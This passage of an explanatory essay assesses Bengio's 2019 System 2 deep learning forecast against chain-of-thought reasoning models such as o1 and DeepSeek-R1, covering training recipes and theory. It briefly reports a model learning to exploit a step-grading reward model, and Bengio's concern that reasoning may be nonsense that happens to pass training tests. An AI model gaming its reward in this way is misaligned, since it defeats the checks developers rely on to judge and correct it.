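# Bengio's 2019 "System 2 deep learning" forecast, scored against chain-of-thought reasoning models

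## What Bengio predicted in December 2019

System 2 deep learning is Yoshua Bengio's term for neural networks that can reason slowly and deliberately as well as recognize patterns quickly. Bengio, a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and then scientific director of the research institute Mila, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for his work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He presented the idea on December 11, 2019, in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver. From 2022 on, language models started to solve hard problems by writing a chain of thought (intermediate steps before the final answer), and developers later trained reasoning models to do this at length. These models used transformers, a network design that was already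 standard when Bengio spoke. Whether they count for or against his forecast depends on what he said was missing from deep learning.

The two systems come from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman used System 1 for fast, intuitive thinking and System 2 for slow, deliberate, sequential thinking. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reported that Bengio used driving as his example. People steer by habit and chat with a passenger on a familiar route, but have to concentrate, read the signs and consult a map in a strange city. Bengio wrote "Current DL" under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2 on his slide.

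In 2019, deep learning was strong at System 1 tasks. Networks classified images and recognized faces, often more accurately than people, but they needed a lot of data. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota had needed 45,000 years' worth of play to beat the world champions. Bengio opened by asking whether it would be enough to use larger datasets, larger models and faster computers, or, in his words, to "just get a bigger brain". He answered that AI was still far from human level, and that systems needed too many examples and human labels and made stupid mistakes. He listed three things they lacked: generalization to new conditions, higher-level cognition (abstract concepts, ways of combining them, and a grasp of cause and effect), and the perspective of an agent that models its world and seeks knowledge.

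Test cases are out-of-distribution when they come from different circumstances than the training data. Classical learning theory assumes that both come from the same circumstances, and practitioners shuffle their data to make this true. In Bengio's view, shuffling destroys information about how the world changes. He emphasized systematic generalization, which is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, including ones that never occur in training. For example, someone who has never heard of escaping from a car by smashing the window with a headrest still understands the idea at once. Bengio noted that deep learning was "not very successful" at this.

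### The proposed ingredients

Attention came first. It is a learned operation by which a network selects which pieces of information to use at each step, and in the talk's abstract Bengio called it a key ingredient for focusing computation on a few concepts at a time. His own group had helped to introduce it for machine translation, where the next French word usually depends on a few English words, and on different ones each time. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, give the standard form. Every stored item has a key, which works like a name or type, and a value, which is its content. The network compares a query with all the keys and turns the matches into weights that sum to one:

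$$w_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i w_i\,v_i$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of item $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The result is a weighted average of the values. If one weight is close to 1, the network in effect selects that item and copies its value.

For Bengio, the interesting part of attention was the key, which can serve as a name for the value it accompanies. In an ordinary network, each unit takes its input from fixed neighbors. With attention, the connections change from moment to moment, and if a name accompanies each value, the network can treat its inputs as a programmer treats variables. One rule about falling objects can then apply to any ball that matches the rule's variable. On his slide, Bengio credited transformers with already manipulating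 sets of objects. Because attention was already in use in 2019, its presence alone in a later reasoning model doesn't count as a success for the forecast. Goyal and Bengio specified what attention still lacked: discrete types, hard choices between candidates, and a way to work out which modules and variables belong together in a given context.

Bengio called the second ingredient the consciousness prior. A prior, or inductive bias, is an assumption built into a learning system that favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This one borrows from Bernard Baars's Global Workspace Theory, in which many specialized brain processes run in parallel, but only a few items at a time pass through a bottleneck, and the brain then broadcasts them to all the other processes. In the machine version, which Bengio first proposed in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), an encoder turns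 the input into a large unconscious state, and attention selects a tiny conscious state from it, containing about as much information as a sentence. The conscious state then influences what the system perceives and does next.

Why would such a bottleneck help? Bengio's answer was an assumption about the world, or at least about the concepts people have words for. Let $V$ be the set of all high-level variables. Their joint probability, he proposed, has the form of a sparse factor graph:

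$$P(V)\;\propto\;\prod_{k} f_k\left(V_{S_k}\right)$$

Each factor $f_k$ scores how well the values of the variables in one subset $S_k$ fit together. Any joint distribution can take this form if the subsets can be arbitrarily large, so the substantive assumption is that they are small. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" involves very few variables and still makes a strong prediction. By contrast, three pixels rarely determine the value of a fourth. Separate concepts can still depend strongly on each other, as a hand and the ball it holds do, although much work on learned representations had assumed that the variables were independent. If dependencies between concepts involve so few variables, a reasoner needs to consider only a handful at each step, and a small workspace hardly limits it.

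### Learning which way causes run

Bengio expected the third ingredient, causal structure, to help a learner generalize to new conditions. Without some assumption about how conditions change, there is no reason to expect what is learned in one setting to hold in another. Bengio assumed that changes are local, because most result from an intervention, in which a variable is set from outside, and an intervention directly affects only one or a few mechanisms. A learner that represents these mechanisms separately would then have little to relearn.

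*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a method for telling cause from effect. For example, rain ($A$) causes people to open umbrellas ($B$). A model can store the joint distribution as $P(A)P(B\mid A)$ or as $P(B)P(A\mid B)$, and the two do equally well on data from a single setting. If the weather changes, only $P(A)$ is different, because people respond to rain as they did before. If each variable has $N$ possible values, a model with the right causal direction has to re-estimate only the $N-1$ numbers in $P(A)$. A model with the wrong direction has to re-estimate all $N^2-1$ of its numbers (99 rather than 9 when $N=10$), because by Bayes' rule the change in $P(A)$ alters both $P(B)$ and $P(A\mid B)$.

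In 10,000 simulated runs with $N=10$, the right model did adapt faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data both models ended in the same place. The method uses that early gap as a training signal. A parameter $\gamma$ expresses the belief that $A$ causes $B$, and the learner adjusts it to minimize

$$\mathcal{R}=-\log\left[\sigma(\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{A\to B}+\bigl(1-\sigma(\gamma)\bigr)\mathcal{L}_{B\to A}\right]$$

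where $\sigma$ squeezes $\gamma$ into a probability and each $\mathcal{L}$ is the likelihood that one model accumulates while it adapts. Belief moves toward the faster learner, and nobody has to tell the system what the intervention was. The demonstration is a small one, on synthetic data, and it works best when the change falls on the cause. Had people's response to rain changed instead, the right model would have had to relearn 90 of its 99 numbers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks in that case.

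### Modules that take turns

Bengio showed an architecture to go with these ideas, called Recurrent Independent Mechanisms. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) splits a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory along, into several modules. Each module has its own parameters and is meant to specialize in one mechanism and combine with others as needed. At each time step, every module computes how much attention it pays to the current input compared with a blank input. The few modules with the highest attention to the input become active and update their memories, each by its own rule, while the others keep theirs unchanged. The active modules then read from the rest, again through attention.

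The experiments tested whether this helps when conditions change. In one task, the network received a short sequence of characters followed by a stretch of blanks, and had to reproduce the sequence. With 50 blanks in training and 200 in the test, the modular network still made no measurable error (a loss of 0.00), while a transformer had a loss of 0.54 and the LSTM, the standard recurrent network, had a loss of about 4. After training on four bouncing balls, modular networks also predicted the motion of six to eight better than an LSTM did. They also beat the LSTM on many Atari games.

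The case for the modular network is good against the LSTM but thin against the transformer, which became the more important comparison. Besides the copying task, the main experiments include a transformer only in a test on handwritten digits at unfamiliar resolutions. At the highest resolution, the best modular network reached 38.1% accuracy and the transformer 22.9%, but a modular network with five of its six modules active at a time got 22.1%. Goyal and colleagues said they were not trying to beat highly optimized baselines.

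### Not a return to symbolic AI

Bengio's proposal, with its variables, rules and recombinable pieces of knowledge, resembled the AI of the 1970s and 1980s, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. He shared many of its goals, including systematic generalization, knowledge in small exchangeable pieces and references to objects, but rejected its methods. He thought a workable system had to learn on a large scale, tie its concepts to perception, represent them as patterns over many units and handle uncertainty. When an audience member called the proposal a hybrid, he declined the label, and according to TechTalks he insisted on "a path from where we are now".

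Search was a further reason, and it underlies the hypothesis on his last slide that System 2 needs a good System 1 to be efficient. A reasoner who considers every possible plan never finishes. People use intuition to come up with a few candidates and then deliberate on those, so System 2 relies on System 1 for most of the search. This part of the forecast is favorable to scaling, which summaries of the talk as an attack on big models tend to omit.

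### Sharper versions, 2020 to 2023

Two months later in New York, Bengio (2020) also argued in *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing* that "some inductive biases / priors are necessary" because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method is best for every problem. That is true, but a transformer has inductive biases too, and the theorem gives no reason to think that Bengio's are the missing ones. He also presented recombinable modules as a consequence of the sparse factor graph, a closer connection than he had made in the keynote.

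Bengio's firmest statement is in his review with Anirudh Goyal, first posted in November 2020. In the August 2022 revision, they call larger datasets and more computing power "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases". Two other remarks in the paper soften this. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as a kind of "training data in disguise", for which more data can substitute, though perhaps exponentially more, and they expect its advantage to shrink on very large datasets. They also allow that an inductive bias may lie in how people train a network rather than in its architecture. If enough data can substitute for structure, the claim of necessity is really a claim about how much data a network needs without it. Counting training methods as inductive biases would also make the forecast easier to satisfy and less informative.

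Bengio's New Year letter on neural nets that reason is undated, but it appeared in The Batch's *Hopes for 2023 from Yoshua Bengio, Been Kim, Douwe Kiela, Reza Zadeh*, which the newsletter's archive lists under December 28, 2022, four weeks after the release of ChatGPT. "Simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap," Bengio wrote. He partly blamed training, which teaches text generators to predict the next word but doesn't make them build an internal structure of concepts and relations. He favored the generative flow network, a method from his group that builds a graph of concepts one node or edge at a time, but he expected other approaches to emerge too.

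The last of these texts is *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, a blog post Bengio wrote with his doctoral student Edward Hu. They granted in their first line that scaling seems to work very well, but called it "unlikely to resolve these reliability issues", meaning factual errors and unpredictable behavior. They argued that a language model uses one network as both a world model and an inference machine, which finds good answers given the world model's knowledge. The world model should be compact, like the few rules of Go, while the inference machine has to be huge, like the network that plays Go at champion level. They wanted to separate the two and train the large network on endless questions put to the small model. They warned that a System 2 network alone would fail for the same reason symbolic AI had failed, the lack of fast inference. For the short term, they suggested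 getting language models to produce "an inner voice" that partly explains the words before or after it.

That suggestion is close to a chain of thought. When Bengio and Hu published the post in March 2023, researchers had known for more than a year that prompting could elicit one.

The post's main evidence was the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the organizers' paper, reports 99 entries and 11 prizes, all of the lowest grade because no task met the criteria for the higher ones. In one winning task, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, after seeing examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad one happened to lose. Larger models more often judged the bet by its outcome instead of its odds. Bengio and Hu inferred that robust reasoning needs additional inductive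 biases.

Their inference was already in doubt. Four months before the post, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that *inverse scaling* reversed on six of the eleven tasks when researchers tried still larger models. A single worked example in the prompt removed the downward trend on all eleven, and with written reasoning steps, performance on many of the tasks improved steadily with model size. These methods were limited because someone had to write the examples and steps by hand for each task, but they needed no new architecture.

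Inverse scaling has persisted. GPT-4 failed an example from a task that requires copying a sentence without correcting its spelling mistake. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger open models do worse than smaller ones. They make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. Since this last result is a fault in step-by-step reasoning, it is a poor argument for adding more of it.

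### Four claims and three verdicts

Taken together, the keynote and its sequels make four claims that later systems can test:

1. Scale alone is not enough, and deliberate step-by-step reasoning must be added.
2. The addition extends deep learning and does not return to symbolic AI.
3. It needs attention over objects, and modules that the system can recombine.
4. It needs causal structure to generalize out-of-distribution.

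A claim is *borne out* if the systems that gained the ability have what Bengio called necessary and rely on it for that ability. It is *bypassed* if systems gained the ability without it, and *open* if the evidence is inconclusive. The claims about modules and causal structure are easier to refute than the first claim because they name a mechanism, while almost any success short of pure scaling would fit the first.

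Bengio gave no dates or probabilities, so his forecast can't be scored on timing or calibration, and an ability still missing in 2026 does not refute him. A claim that something is necessary for an ability can still be refuted without a deadline, if somebody builds the ability without it. His complaint about sample efficiency is not scored here because it concerns how much data a system needs to learn, and a reasoning model could meet all four claims after reading a million times more text than any person.

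## How reasoning models were built, and how Bengio revised his view

Language models learned to reason in writing after researchers changed first the prompt and then the training. The network's design stayed much the same, so their history is evidence about which of Bengio's ingredients were needed.

In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed the prompt by putting eight solved problems, with the working written out, before each new math question. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The written working adds the 6 balls in the cans to his 5 to get 11. The new question is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only Roger's final answer, but when the example included the working, it wrote out 23 − 20 =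 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 and reached the correct answer, 9.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, from 17.9% to 56.9% without retraining. Wei and colleagues also tried a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a name. The examples in the prompt used two-word names. On four-word names, PaLM scored 0% without written steps and 63.0% with them, a modest instance of the out-of-distribution generalization that Bengio had found missing.

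Wei and colleagues observed that larger models alone had not been enough for hard arithmetic and symbolic tasks, which agrees with Bengio's first claim. But writing out steps did not help small models, because their steps were fluent but made no sense. PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored 4.9% on GSM8K without written steps and 4.1% with them. That fits the hypothesis on Bengio's last slide, that System 2 needs a good System 1.

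### From prompting to training

Prompting only draws out steps that a model can already write. OpenAI's o1, released in preview on September 12, 2024, was trained to write better ones. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's reasoning ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training reinforces those that earn a reward. The main test was the AIME, a 15-problem exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

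o1's accuracy rose steadily with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the time it spent on each answer. But OpenAI did not publish the algorithm and hid the raw chains of thought from users, so outsiders could not tell what else had gone into the model.

### DeepSeek-R1's recipe

Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek gave R1 other training as well, to make its output readable and the model useful for general purposes. Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text.

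Training R1-Zero repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a question and writes 16 separate answers, each with its reasoning first.
2. A program scores each answer. A math answer earns 1 if the final result matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and code has to pass a set of tests. A further reward of equal weight is for putting the reasoning between the right tags.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the others in the group.
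4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization. If the $G$ answers to a question earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

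Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and 4 are correct. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

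The update then maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Bigl(\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta D_i\Bigr)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model gives to answer $i$, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. Raising $\rho_i$ for a correct answer or lowering it for a wrong one increases the total. The clip removes any benefit from moving $\rho_i$ outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. $D_i$ penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, and its weight $\beta$ is small, at 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

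PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, and predicting the reward is hard when the model may later retract what it has written. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for the second network.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. The model's answers grew longer, though it was not rewarded for length. It began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one stage it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often in its reasoning.

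The model may have learned some of this reasoning from text it had already read. DeepSeek-V3-Base had trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check, Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. So the method doesn't depend on copying o1, though it needs a capable starting model. In DeepSeek's early trials, general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters repeated themselves as their answers grew longer, and failed to improve.

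### What became of the human labels

On his 2019 slide, Bengio listed human-provided labels among deep learning's weaknesses. DeepSeek's recipe doesn't require anyone to write out the reasoning steps or mark them as right or wrong, but it still requires known final answers. The reinforcement-learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Exam writers had supplied many of the answers, though programs generated some of the logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to grade them.

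People did more of the work on R1 than on R1-Zero. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. After the first round of training on this data, the AIME score fell to 59.0%, from R1-Zero's 77.9%. The finished R1 reached 79.8%. It improved much more at following instructions and pleasing users, where no program can check the answer. Checkable answers therefore replaced most human labels in mathematics and programming, but far fewer in tasks such as writing. People also wrote most of the text from which the base model learned language.

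### The 2019 ingredients, one by one

R1 is the best test of the forecast's third and fourth claims because its construction is public.

| Proposed ingredient | In DeepSeek-R1? |
|---|---|
| Attention | Yes, as in the transformers of 2019 |
| Sequential reasoning in language | Yes, as the chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, and it produced most of the gain in reasoning |
| Small workspace over a sparse factor graph | No explicit graph; a loose resemblance to the workspace |
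| Recombinable reasoning modules | None built for the purpose |
| Causal training objective | No |
| Generative flow network (GFlowNet) | No |

The ingredients at the top of the table are also the less distinctive ones. Bengio had described System 2 on his slide as "sequential" and "linguistic", and a chain of thought is both. In the keynote abstract, he wrote that progress in reinforcement learning was opening the door to "novel deep architectures and training frameworks". Reasoning models did use a new training framework, but they didn't need a novel architecture.

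The workspace is harder to judge. Each word a model writes is a single choice from a fixed vocabulary and influences everything that follows, much as Bengio's small conscious state was supposed to. But his workspace held about a sentence at a time, while R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) and attend to all the earlier ones at every step. Its training did not require the reasoning to proceed through small groups of variables.

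No part of the reward concerned cause and effect either. An answer earned the same reward whether the model understood why the result held or reached it by a lucky mistake. The model may have learned causal facts from its training text, but Bengio proposed training models to learn causal structure directly, for instance by rewarding the model that adapts fastest after an intervention.

The GFlowNet, which Bengio favored in 2022, has a different goal from DeepSeek's method. It learns to produce each finished graph, or other object $x$, with a probability proportional to its reward, $P(x)\propto R(x)$. If two explanations of some data are equally good, a GFlowNet should produce both equally often, while an algorithm that maximizes reward may produce only one of them. That difference would matter to a scientist who wants to know which explanations are still possible, but much less on an exam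 with one correct answer per question.

DeepSeek also tried more elaborate methods, including a reward model that graded individual steps and Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo had used to look ahead in the game of Go. Step grading failed because steps are hard to define and to judge, and because the model learned to exploit the grader. Tree search struggled because a text can continue in an enormous number of ways. DeepSeek's experience shows that a strong reasoning model can do without these methods, though Guo and colleagues caution that their failures don't show the methods can't work.

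### Are experts modules?

The best candidate for a module in R1 is the expert. DeepSeek-V3-Base is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. As in the Recurrent Independent Mechanisms of 2019, each part has its own parameters and only a few parts are active at a time.

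DeepSeek's experts serve a different purpose from Bengio's modules, though. Bengio wanted each module to capture one mechanism in the world, keep its own memory and combine with others in new situations. An expert keeps no memory of its own, and the router picks experts again for every token in each mixture-of-experts layer. DeepSeek chose the design for efficiency as well as capability, and balanced the load so that no expert would be overused. Some experts may specialize, but DeepSeek did not train them to represent separate mechanisms.

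An experiment in the same paper makes the question less important, because it shows that a model can learn to reason without experts. Guo and colleagues applied large-scale reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, in which every parameter is active for every token. The trained model scored 47.0% on the AIME, close to the 50.0% of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size. Training might still create specialized parts inside a dense network, but Bengio proposed building them in.

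### Reasoning models in late 2026

Reasoning models have since solved problems far harder than those on high-school exams. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting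 harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent advocate of neurosymbolic AI, thinks such successes support his side. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that the industry had long resisted this idea, then vindicated it by accident. On this reading, a model that runs code or submits a proof to a checker is partly symbolic, because a conventional program handles part of the task. If Marcus is right, the second claim in Bengio's forecast, that deep learning could be extended without a return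 to symbolic AI, would be in doubt.

Marcus doesn't regard symbols as a cure-all. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praised a hybrid system for using nearly a hundred times less energy, but noted that it was built for one purpose. Others reject the hybrid approach altogether. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

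The best reply to Marcus is that the main gains came without tools. R1 could not use a calculator or a search engine, and it still solved about four in five AIME problems. The same holds for prompting: written steps added 39.0 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K, and an external calculator added only 1.7 more. (Weaker models gained more from the calculator on some tests, since they made more arithmetic mistakes.)

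Marcus has a better case on training. The programs that checked R1's answers and ran its code are symbolic, and the training recipe fails without reliable checks of this kind. Lean likewise made it possible to trust a 17-million-line proof. But a checker only accepts or rejects what the network proposes. Bengio had rejected reasoning by rules that programmers write, and his position allows for a trained network that calls a calculator or learns from one.

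### Bengio's verdicts, 2024 to 2026

Within ten weeks of o1's release, Bengio (2024) responded to it in *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, a Financial Times article published on November 19. He again contrasted System 1 with System 2 and described o1 as AI with internal deliberation. He wrote that he and many of his colleagues thought AI might soon reason as well as people do, citing AIME scores of about 13% for GPT-4o and 83% for o1. Both scores came from a vote among 64 answers. He also wrote that the 83% score placed o1 among the top 500 students, but that ranking belongs to the 93% it scored with 1,000 attempts.

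In the article, he called extra thinking time a new form of scaling, alongside more data and larger models. He did not mention modules or causal structure. He noted that o1 struggled with complex planning, and he thought it was unclear how to combine the broad knowledge of language models with powerful reasoning.

He was less guarded in a talk the following April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025). He said reasoning models had broken through barriers in reasoning, programming and abstraction that he and others had "thought were still many years into the future". The 2019 keynote gave no dates, so this remark is the clearest sign of the timetable he had in mind, which was too slow. He credited much of the progress in AI capabilities to scaling, along with better algorithms. He thought the largest remaining gap between AI and humans was in planning over long tasks.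 METR's time horizon was then doubling every seven months, and he extrapolated this trend to human level in about five years. The doubling time has since roughly halved.

In the same talk, he still asked for a different kind of reasoning, something like a chain of thought made up of the causes and justifications of what the system observes. He explained this at more length in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Architecture no longer mattered to him, and his planned system could use "transformers, whatever works best". He wanted to change the training objective and how the data is presented.

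Bengio objects that current chains of thought are "not constrained to actually have arguments that can be decomposed" as a mathematical proof can. A model may write nonsense that happens to pass the tests used in training. This fairly describes what can happen with a reward like R1-Zero's, which depends only on the final answer and the format.

Bengio's alternative is a model that estimates the probability that a statement is true and supports the estimate with other statements in ordinary language, which can include causal explanations. Training selects these supporting statements for how well they explain the data. If many people write that the Earth is flat, a model trained to imitate text learns to produce that sentence in the right context. Bengio's model would have to explain why people wrote it. A shared false belief would be a better explanation than a flat Earth, which conflicts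 with everything else the model has learned about the planet. Bengio also wants to train the model without reinforcement learning, which he considered a promising tool in 2019 but now considers dangerous.

By 2026, Bengio had given up the claim that reasoning needs a special architecture, at least for the system he wanted to build. He kept the emphasis on causal explanation and on knowledge in separable pieces, but moved both into the training objective. This was consistent with his earlier review with Goyal, which counted training methods as inductive biases. He now presents both ideas mainly as a way to make AI honest, no longer as requirements for reasoning, though he believes they could also make AI more capable. At the time of the interview, he had mathematical arguments for the honesty claim, but the experiments were still to come, starting with models of fewer than 10 billion parameters.

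## What theory says about written steps and causal knowledge

DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason without most of the ingredients on Bengio's list. Its success doesn't explain why written steps help, or show whether a model has to learn about causes to cope with new conditions. Several theorems address these questions for idealized learners.

### Why a fixed number of layers falls short

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all positions at once. A longer input therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps. This makes it hard to track the ball in a long shell game, where a ball lies under one of five cups and someone keeps swapping two cups. A person follows the swaps one by one. A parallel machine can work out the combined effect of each neighboring pair of swaps, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for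 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. A long enough game therefore needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform. Complexity theorists conjecture that no other method would let such a network handle games of any length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains by writing intermediate steps before it answers. Their earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. If the usual conjectures hold, this class excludes tracking the ball in a shell game and determining whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another.

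Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the model may write before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\bigl(t(n)^2+n^2\bigr)$$

Here $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens. $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. If $t(n)$ is a polynomial such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, both ends of the formula describe polynomial time, so transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

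The shell game needs only about one token per swap, to note where the ball is. About $n^2$ tokens are enough for the one-way street problem, where $n$ is the length of the input. Writing only $\log n$ tokens, or about 20 when $n$ is a million, adds little, and the model still can't solve the street problem if the conjectures hold.

In the proof of the left-hand side, each written token stands for one step of the Turing machine and records the machine's new internal state, the symbols it wrote on its tapes and the directions it moved. Because no token holds a whole tape, the transformer finds the symbol at the machine's current position by adding up the recorded moves, then using attention to pick out the latest token that wrote there. The position serves as a name and the symbol as its value, which is what interested Bengio about attention in 2019. For the right-hand side, a conventional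 program runs the transformer and compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the total length.

The construction uses a modified transformer. Attention has to weight all its best matches equally and ignore everything else, a token can't attend to itself, and each layer can normalize a chosen part of its input, which standard transformers don't do. Numerical precision also has to grow slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related finite-precision result by Li and colleagues that written steps let a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

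This supports Bengio's first claim, that scale alone is not enough, in a limited sense. Adding layers gives a transformer more steps in sequence, but adding training data or widening the layers does not. Any fixed number of layers falls short on a long enough problem, whereas the number of written steps can grow with the problem. The theorem doesn't establish how long a problem has to be before a model with, say, 100 layers fails. The handicap also comes from the transformer's design, since recurrent networks, such as Bengio's modular one, already have something like the memory that a chain of thought gives a transformer.

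Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that they studied what a transformer can represent, not what it learns. The limits apply to every trained model, but training may not produce the abilities. PaLM with 8 billion parameters could write steps, but they didn't help it. R1-Zero is better evidence that training can produce useful steps.

### Why steps help with easy questions

Written steps also help with questions that need little computation, such as "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia pages on countries name the capital and pages on cities describe the climate, but a page on a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "Paris" can combine the two facts. In *Why think step by step?* (2023), Prystawski, Li and Goodman proposed that reasoning is useful when training data has this local structure, with closely related things appearing together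 in small, overlapping groups.

Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 0 or 1, and that $C$ depends on $A$ only through $B$. The training data contains many examples of $A$ with $B$ and of $B$ with $C$, but none of $A$ with $C$. From the examples, a model learns that $P(B{=}1\mid A{=}1)=0.9$, $P(C{=}1\mid B{=}1)=0.8$ and $P(C{=}1\mid B{=}0)=0.1$. It can then work out a probability for the pair it has never seen:

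$$P(C{=}1\mid A{=}1)=0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73$$

A model that answers directly can use only how common $C$ is. If $B$ is 1 half the time overall, $C$ is 1 in 45% of cases, so the model would answer 0.45. A model that writes a value for $B$ first will write 1 nine times out of ten and then give $C$ a probability of 0.8. The rest of the time it will write 0 and give $C$ a probability of 0.1. Neither answer is right by itself, but their average over many attempts is the correct value, 0.73.

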